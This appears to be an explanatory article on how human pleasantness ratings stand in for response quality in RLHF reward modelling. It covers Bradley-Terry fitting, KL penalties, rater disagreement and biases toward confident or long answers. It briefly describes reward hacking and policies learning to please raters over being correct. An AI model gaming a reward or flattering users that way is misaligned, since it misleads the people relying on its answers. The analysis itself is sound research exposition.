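# Human pleasantness ratings as proxies for response quality in reward modelling

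## How do people's ratings become the reward a model is trained on?

Developers first train a language model to continue documents, most of them from the internet. At that stage, the model may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages of training, together called post-training, one of which uses people's opinions of the model's responses. The standard method for that stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings as a single number. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

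Developers use ratings as a proxy for their target, response quality, which means how correct, complete, relevant and useful a response is to the person, including later on. But a rating measures the person's reaction at the moment of reading, which also depends on pleasantness, or how agreeable the response feels apart from whether it is correct or serves the reader. Because training optimizes the model for higher ratings, differences between ratings and quality can affect how the model behaves.

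Before it was used for chatbots, the method was developed for tasks whose reward nobody could write down. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person compared short clips of simulated robots or Atari-playing agents, and the system learned a reward function from the choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, because existing automatic metrics tracked human judgement poorly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions and produced InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

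### A person chooses

In an invented example, someone pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Response A calls the letter warm and confident, suggests cutting one adverb, and wishes the applicant luck. Response B points out that the third paragraph still names the company from an earlier application. A rater reads the prompt and both responses, then clicks on one.

Reward models are most often trained on clicks of this kind, but developers collect other ratings too. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes scores from 1 to 5 for a single response, graded scales running from "A much better" to "B much better", thumbs up or down inside a product, and the pairs of responses that ChatGPT has shown its users side by side. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep the scores as supporting information. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score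 each response from 1 to 7, then rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

Much of the detail in people's ratings is lost before training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface at Anthropic that let raters say how strongly they preferred a response. The team dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a moderate preference counted as much as a strong one.

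The raters vary between projects. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on two freelancing platforms, and early on about 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. They selected workers mainly by how well they wrote in their conversations with the model, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project at NVIDIA, with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. People with relevant degrees handled scientific questions, and people who had worked as software engineers handled code. Annotators could search the web to check a claim but could not consult a language model.

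It also matters whether the rater wrote the prompt. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, as users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged replies to prompts that customers had written, so a contractor rating the cover-letter responses would not be the person applying for the job. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor's guess at the customer's intention could be wrong.

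None of these projects explicitly asked people to rate pleasantness. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to "choose the more helpful and honest response", and Bai and colleagues largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT defined helpful, truthful and harmless at some length. For borderline cases, they included a guiding question: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task? A person can answer that in good faith and still base the answer partly on tone. The same instructions list clear language, kindness and respect among the marks of a good output, so raters were meant to count some of the qualities that make a response agreeable.

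When OpenAI's raters produced the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learned from those choices. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### The choices become a score

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number instead of the next word. To get from clicks to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

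$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response's chance rises to 73% with a reward gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

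Fitting runs this backwards. For each pair in the data, with $y_w$ the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over, training adjusts the reward model to shrink the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, the loss is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, a one-point gap gives the smallest total loss, so training moves the scores toward that gap. Real datasets seldom have 100 ratings of one pair. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT had a single rater, so the reward model has to learn from many similar pairs, such as those comparing a warm reply with a corrective one.

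Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural point that means "acceptable", and Stiennon and colleagues had to pick one by setting the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative on the screen. Both may be wrong, and the preferred wrong answer still gets the higher reward.

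The other is that a gap records how often people choose a response and is silent on how much the choice matters. Perhaps 73 raters liked response A slightly more, while 27 noticed that the applicant was about to send a letter to the wrong company. The Bradley-Terry fit still awards A its extra point. (How often raters split like this, and why, is a subject of its own.)

### The score becomes a target

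The language model now goes back into training. Researchers call it the policy, written $\pi$, and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. Training samples responses from the policy, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this would chase the score anywhere, so developers add a charge for moving away from the policy they started with, $\pi_0$:

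$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

In words: the average reward of the policy's responses to prompts from a collection $D$, minus the KL divergence divided by $\beta$. The KL divergence is a measure of how far the policy has moved, namely the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over the responses it now gives. A larger $\beta$ makes movement cheaper, and so puts more optimisation pressure on the reward. (Stiennon and Ouyang and their colleagues write the formula the other way up, with a coefficient that multiplies the KL term. Ouyang's coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 50 here.)

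Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. The reward model's scores for very different responses are extrapolations, because nobody has rated responses like them.

The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. In the cover letter example, if A and B are the only two candidates and the starting policy is equally likely to write either, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ writes A 73% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With $\beta = 5$ it writes A more than 99% of the time, even though about a quarter of the raters preferred B. A finite training run may not reach this optimum, but it moves the policy towards it.

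Stiennon and colleagues started from one policy, used one reward model, and trained with $\beta$ at 10, about 14 and 20. The resulting policies had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. Teams can also repeat the process by collecting new ratings on the newest policy and refitting the reward model. Anthropic did this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

There is a simpler way to apply the same pressure, called best-of-N, which leaves the policy's weights alone. Draw $N$ responses from the starting policy, score them all and keep the winner:

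$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

Best-of-N selection becomes stronger as $N$ grows. Stiennon and colleagues calculate its distance from the starting policy as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 for 8 samples and only 5.2 for 512. By this measure best-of-N is a gentle optimiser, but it takes a lot of compute, since choosing one response from 512 requires generating them all. Under either method, enough pressure can produce reward hacking, where the score rises but quality stays the same or gets worse.

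### Pleasantness, judged quality and quality

Somewhere between the click and the trained policy, the pipeline has run together three quantities:

- how pleasant the response was to read
- how good the rater judged it to be
- how good it was

A rater's click expresses a judgement, which the reward model learns to predict. Developers then use the prediction as though it measured quality. Pleasantness affects the judgement because people's feelings about a text influence how they assess it.

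In the cover-letter case, response A is more pleasant but response B is better. A rater who reads the letter closely will probably choose B. A rater who skims it sees a friendly reply and a fussy one, and chooses A. Both have judged sincerely and followed the instruction to pick the more helpful response. Their choices enter the dataset in the same format, so a choice of A because it was kinder looks identical to a choice of A because it was right. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model cannot separate the two afterwards, however carefully it is done. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert makes the broader point that the single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the design of the interface.

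Early projects soon found that raters' judgments could differ from actual quality. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet Bai and colleagues found that the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which they could have checked with a click. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the model learned to write text that raters considered good but researchers thought was fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, after which raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. These changes bring ratings closer to the researchers' idea of quality, which is a sensible standard for summaries of Reddit posts but a less obvious one for advice about somebody's life.

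Even so, the ratings capture some of a response's quality. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time against 41% for GPT-3, according to Ouyang and colleagues, even though its training data ranked helpfulness above truthfulness. Those models are old (GPT-3 dates from 2020, InstructGPT from 2022) and the baseline was low, but a reward based only on pleasantness would be unlikely to halve the rate of fabrication. An agreeable manner can also be part of a response's quality, as in a gentle reply to a grieving person, but the reward can't favour gentleness only where it helps.

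### Where human ratings stand in 2026

Human ratings no longer supply all of the reward, and for many tasks they supply none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, recommends a verifiable reward wherever a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a unit test. Learned reward models are still used for open-ended helpfulness, which programs mostly can't check. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. Ratings are therefore used mainly on tasks where there are few other ways to tell that a pleasant answer was a poor one.

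Even in RLHF, people's ratings often shape the reward only indirectly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists AI-generated feedback among the main developments in RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes an RLHF stage that collects no new human ratings. It takes prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, but trains the policy on scores from an existing open reward model instead of the human choices recorded in that dataset. Lambert reports that many teams do something similar to avoid the cost of collecting ratings, which can reach about $500,000 for a smaller contract.

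Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular commercial models, but that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. This is decent evidence that these companies still value human work, but weaker evidence that they value human ratings, since people also write prompts and difficult tasks.

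Companies also pay for human ratings to test finished models. Arena, a public site where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell these comparisons to companies, according to Lambert. A developer that uses these votes to choose between two versions of a model is selecting for what people like to read, even if no human ratings were used in training.

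## How far do raters agree with each other and with themselves?

When only one person rates a pair, as with most of the InstructGPT comparisons, a second person would quite often choose the other response, and the same person might do so on another day. Reliability is whether repeated measurements agree, and validity is whether they measure the intended thing, which here is response quality. Researchers know much more about the reliability of ratings than about their validity, because they can study reliability without knowing which response was better.

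### Agreement between people

In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that two researchers chose the same summary 73% of the time (±4 points). Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), but OpenAI had trained them to judge as the researchers did, so this figure reflects close supervision. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among the contractors who supplied training data and 77% among a separate group who did not.

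Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's crowdworkers looser instructions and found that the workers matched researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *Diffusion Reward Models* as a reason to doubt that each response has one stable score.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses individual ratings from two datasets with several raters per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences. Raters disagreed about which response was better, and at least one had a strong preference, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

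The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so agreement measured on that release would overstate how much the raters agreed.

### The best score a reward model can get

Developers often test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the response a rater chose. If raters disagree, no reward model can score 100% on this test. Suppose a share $m$ of people would choose the more popular response in a pair. The best prediction is always the popular response, which matches a random person's choice with probability $m$. Two random people agree with probability

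$$a = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If every pair were equally contentious, 73% agreement would mean that $m$ is 84%, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of individual choices. But pairs differ in how contentious they are. If raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would still be 73%, but a perfect reward model would match only 73% of choices. Every other mixture gives a ceiling between these two values. For 63% agreement, the range is 63% to 75%, if we treat Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers as one pool of raters (which they weren't).

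Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and these matched individual raters about 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Some of the mismatches were unavoidable because raters disagreed with each other, so no model could match them all. A developer can raise both the highest possible score and the model's own score by testing only on pairs that raters agree on, without changing the reward model.

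The ceiling applies to predicting one person's choice. A reward model learns from many people's ratings of similar pairs, so it can predict the majority's choice better than a typical rater would. The majority may not have chosen the better response.

### The same person, asked again

Two raters may score a response differently because they want different things. That explanation is less plausible when one rater gives the same response two different scores.

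Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses. For *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States scored how harmful English prompts were, from 0 to 100. Because that dataset has no scores for responses, it bears on response quality only indirectly.

The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100.

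The greeting is striking, but the percentages overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts and only 65 had identical responses. In more than half of them, the rater may just have liked one response better. (A wider search in the paper's appendix covers 43,933 PRISM pairs and puts the rate at 55%, so the figure also depends heavily on which pairs are counted.)

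The harm data have a similar weakness. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a 15-point difference could reflect good judgement. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a fairer test, and the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

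Ghafouri and colleagues also counted the times a rater scored the milder of two prompts as more harmful by over 15 points. Adding these to the large differences on equivalent pairs gives 78 inconsistent observations, or 11.6%. This is probably a better estimate of the inconsistency rate than 35.7%, although a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

#### Did the raters have an opinion?

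To find out what lay behind the inconsistencies, the researchers narrowed PRISM to cases where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. That left 44, which they sorted by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater had no opinion to report | 25 (57%) | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater formed an opinion on the spot, from whatever stood out | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
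| Measurement artefact: the rater misread the response or the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many of them seemed to have answered without having a view.

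It's plausible that raters do this too, but 44 cases can't show how often. The researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so 57% is the share of those ratings that had no opinion behind them, not the share of all ratings. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so they counted all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and other generic content as non-attitudes. But a rater who had an opinion about greetings and clicked carelessly would produce the same inconsistent ratings.

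#### Does it change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the less consistent raters were systematically more lenient.

This analysis measured inconsistency differently, as the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. Most raters had ratios below 1, so they were more consistent than chance. But a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who carefully distinguishes them will look less consistent than one who condemns everything in the theme. This could account for some of the 13-point difference. In an appendix simulation with panels of five, 17 prompts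 flipped when only the consistent raters were used and 11 when only the inconsistent ones were. The 18.6% figure is therefore best taken as a rough indication that the choice of raters matters.

The researchers argue that inattention alone doesn't explain raters' inconsistency, because it persists among people who passed attention checks and varies with wording and content. This rules out people who never paid attention as the cause, but not lapses by people who usually did.

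They accept that a statistician could add a noise term for each rater, but argue that raters with no opinion and raters whose opinions shift with the wording call for different remedies, and that errors that lean in one direction won't average out at scale. They propose repeating a small subset of items to answer the objection that repeat measurements cost too much. They also expect human judgement to stay important in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even if verifiable rewards replace it elsewhere. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

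### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings in Anthropic's dataset with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. In about 7% of pairs, all eight models scored the response the human chose lower than the alternative. Three new annotators then judged 160 pairs sampled from across the dataset. When they agreed with the eight models rather than the original rater, 64% of cases were plain mistakes by the rater. In one, a user who already had board games in mind asked for other date ideas, and the rater chose the response that suggested board games.

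Mistakes explained only 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed among themselves. The main causes were different thresholds for a good enough response (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions whose answer depends on who is asking (28%). The sample was small, and reward models trained on people's preferences can't be used to establish which preferences are right, but mistaken clicks and disagreements between annotators seem to be largely separate problems.

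Other raters have no preference between the two responses, often because both are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested this by letting people accept more than one response. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority approval. A majority accepted the response in position C on 73 prompts, but it would have won only 14 times if the researchers had kept only the most accepted response for each prompt.

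The researchers argue that the discarded responses reflect different cultural and historical perspectives. The participants' written reasons lend this some support, but the finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-approved responses doesn't. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure does show that acceptable alternatives are common. A rater who must choose between two acceptable responses needs another criterion, and pleasantness is an obvious candidate.

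Raters also interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that one person may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. In the cover-letter example from the previous section, someone who thinks the applicant needs confidence will choose response A, while someone who thinks the applicant needs a correct letter will choose B. Each rater might make the same choice every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently.

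People who share a definition of helpfulness can still disagree about responses to an ambiguous prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Ambiguity contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements they examined. Chua and colleagues point out that the question of when Malaysia became independent can defensibly be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

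Raters also disagree because their tastes and values differ. Among the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, length played a part in 38% of those in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and factual errors or broken outputs in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes. For a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, some raters preferred a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one. In MultiPref, raters also disagreed over which of two refusals was better.

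The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not error. Preference probably is the more common cause, but how much more common is uncertain, because they were classifying other people's motives from the text and their own labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. Wang and colleagues found that HelpSteer2's raters differed by at least two points about correctness on 42% of responses and about helpfulness on 43%. Taste alone can't explain the disagreement about correctness, so some raters must have missed an error or seen one that wasn't there.

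### What averaging removes and what it hides

Developers often handle disagreement by collecting several ratings per pair and keeping the majority choice. Even with one rating per pair, a reward model averages across ratings to some extent.

Suppose there is one right answer, as in the cover-letter case. If two raters err independently and agree 73% of the time, the equation from earlier implies that each is right about 84% or about 16% of the time. In the second case, they agree so often because they usually make the same mistake.

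A majority vote can help or harm, depending on how often individual raters are right. The table assumes that raters' choices are independent, given each rater's chance of being right.

| Raters per panel | Majority is right (each person right 73%) | Two such panels agree | Majority is right (each person right 40%) | Two such panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 82% | 71% | 35% | 54% |
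| 25 | 99% | 99% | 15% | 74% |

Raters who are right 73% of the time make independent slips, and a panel of 25 nearly eliminates them. Raters who are right 40% of the time share a bias. Perhaps most people skim the letter and prefer the warmer reply. Adding more of them makes the result worse, and it also makes the result more repeatable. A developer who tracked only agreement would see it climb from 52% to 74% and conclude that the data were improving, while the share of correct labels fell from 40% to 15%. Agreement is therefore evidence of reliability and not of validity. (Which features of a response create a shared bias is the next section's subject.)

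Averaging ratings removes careless slips and the random clicks of people with no opinion, but not the effect of a shared habit, such as choosing whichever response looks longer when neither seems better.

Averaging hides the other kinds of disagreement. If 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean supportive and 40% take it to mean accurate, the majority label favours the supportive response and doesn't show that raters used two definitions. If a prompt is ambiguous, the majority's interpretation wins, even when a clarifying question would have been the most useful response. If people differ in taste, strong optimisation can lead the policy to write the majority's favourite almost every time, as in the earlier cover-letter calculation, so the minority rarely gets the response it wanted.

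### Predicting a spread of ratings

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives two responses similar scores both when raters are split over which is better and when they all consider the two equally good, so a developer can't tell these cases apart from the scores.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models barely distinguished pairs of responses that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed about. They trained one model on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed about the winner, and 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Two of the leading public reward models of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, couldn't identify contested pairs better than chance either.

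Several teams have since built reward models that predict a distribution of ratings for each response. The commonest version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution. The chance that a rater prefers A to B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. A response that some people love and others hate can now have a middling mean with a large standard deviation, while one that everybody finds adequate has the same mean with a small one.

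Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind on all the individual labels, including whether each preference was slight or strong. It predicted people's choices about as well as a Bradley-Terry model and was better at spotting contested pairs. Given one contested and one uncontested pair, it ranked the contested one as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. A related model that predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. This accuracy is useful for choosing which pairs a person should look at again, but too low to rely on for any single pair.

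*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that choices alone can't determine the spread of a response's scores. If A has a mean score of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, a rater prefers A 76% of the time. Multiplying all four numbers by 3 leaves that percentage unchanged. The same choices could therefore reflect a small difference between two uncontroversial responses or a large difference between two divisive ones.

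Their solution is to ask two further questions about individual responses, such as whether each one is at least acceptable and whether it is good. For example, the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" could be set at 0 and 1. If 84% of ratings clear the lower threshold and 50% clear the higher one, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1. If only 69% clear the lower threshold and the other percentage stays the same, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two questions give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation.

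Existing datasets seldom contain answers to such questions, so Fang and colleagues generated the answers with other reward models and language-model judges. They report better reward models and better-trained policies on four datasets. But the people whose disagreement the model is supposed to represent never answered the two questions that set its scale, and any bias in the generated answers carries over into the model.

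A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits ratings that cluster, tightly or loosely, around an average, but it fits poorly when half of raters give a response the top score and half give it the lowest. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high helpfulness scores, though each response had so few raters that one unusual person can make opinion look split. Their reward model doesn't fix the distribution's shape in advance. It starts from random noise, refines it step by step into a possible score, and repeats this 32 times to build a distribution.

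The model's predicted rating distributions were closer to the human ones than a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall spread for every response. They had several peaks for 63% of the responses that divided raters into low and high scores, but also for 38% of the responses on which raters differed by at most one point, so the model often predicted disagreement where raters largely agreed.

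The extra information helps most when the system can abstain. On one helpfulness benchmark, the reward model chose correctly on 81% of pairs. After setting aside the 30% with the most uncertain predictions, it chose correctly on 88% of the rest. When it had to choose every time, subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each response's mean improved the results by less than half a point. RLHF needs a reward for every response, so abstention helps little unless developers drop contested prompts or have someone review them more closely.

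When raters split, developers would still have to decide whether the policy should serve the majority, avoid responses that a minority hates, or ask the user what they want. Predicting the spread of ratings also doesn't correct a bias that raters share. If nine out of ten people skim the cover letter and prefer the compliment, an accurate model of their ratings will give the compliment a high mean and a small standard deviation. The model would flag the pair as contested only if more of them had read as far as the third paragraph.

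## Which features of a response raise its rating without making it better?

Researchers look for biases that most raters share in two ways. They check which features winning responses tend to have in ordinary ratings, or they change one feature of a response, keep the rest as similar as they can, and compare the ratings. Ordinary ratings are plentiful, but a long or neatly formatted response is often better in other ways too. Matched responses isolate the feature better, although changing only one thing in a text is hard.

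### Refusals cost more than factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined which errors lower a response's score. They collected 900 texts, some written by four language models and the rest taken from human-written references. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or answered a how-to question.

One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten errors:

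- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering something a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misstating information from the prompt
- self-contradiction

A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the score from the errors. Each weight estimates how much the score falls when that error is present.

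Refusal lowered the score far more than factual errors or misstatements of the prompt did. Four other types of error had zero weight, but they occurred in under 1% of texts, and lasso regression sets small contributions to zero. The zero weights therefore don't mean that people tolerate harmful content.

Refusing a reasonable request makes a response worse, so raters were right to penalise it. The small penalty for factual errors is more worrying, but the regression can't show whether raters missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind. The question raters were asked may also have encouraged leniency. Hosking and colleagues told them to imagine they had sent the prompt and asked "how happy would you be with each of the responses?", which is closer to asking about pleasantness than Anthropic's request for the more helpful and honest response.

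### Confident wording hides errors

For a further 1,500 responses, the researchers gave the models instructions that crowdworkers couldn't see. One was to give a cautious and uncertain answer, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to give an authoritative and persuasive answer, as if it knew the topic well. The other two were to use simple language and to use complex language. Because these instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked about 300 responses for errors themselves. The table shows the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

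| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive responses about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in assertive responses less than a third as often as in cautious ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that the assertive style was more accurate.

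The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% amount to roughly 6 and 14 errors, and much of the difference could be due to chance. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to attribute to chance, but it depends on treating the researchers as experts, and they concede that their marks weren't strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but people's reaction to a confident tone has probably changed less.

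A separate group rated how assertive each response was, and these ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertive responses are better or whether good responses strike people as assertive. The second explanation is quite plausible because they labelled the scale "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a response that gives good reasons is persuasive. When the researchers varied the tone themselves, the assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest scores.

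Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same perceived quality score. The researchers offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

### Why raters rely on such cues

Checking a fact takes longer than noticing tone. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring a pair of responses and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. That implies workers typically spent less than 90 seconds scoring a pair and less than three minutes checking one for every type of error. The error-checking instructions included looking facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which would take up most of the three minutes. Workers also agreed much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors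 (0.64).

First impressions affect other judgements too. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that answered a different prompt from the one on the screen. The workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide a response is bad and then expect to find errors in it. The same habit would help a response that makes a good first impression.

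Raters' attention to errors may also affect their scores. The workers who used a checklist to find errors also gave overall scores, and these tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the checklist. The researchers conclude that the checklist influenced the scores, although some of the closer match must come from the same person making both judgements.

Raters have some reason to treat a confident manner and technical vocabulary as signs of knowledge, because among people they often are. But a language model can produce either on request, whether or not its facts are right.

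### Length

Arena, the public comparison site mentioned earlier, has collected a very large set of ordinary ratings. (It was called Chatbot Arena at first, and then LMArena.) To rank the models, its organisers fit a Bradley-Terry model that gives each language model a strength $\beta$, instead of scoring individual responses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group then running the site, adds the style of the two responses to the formula:

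$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

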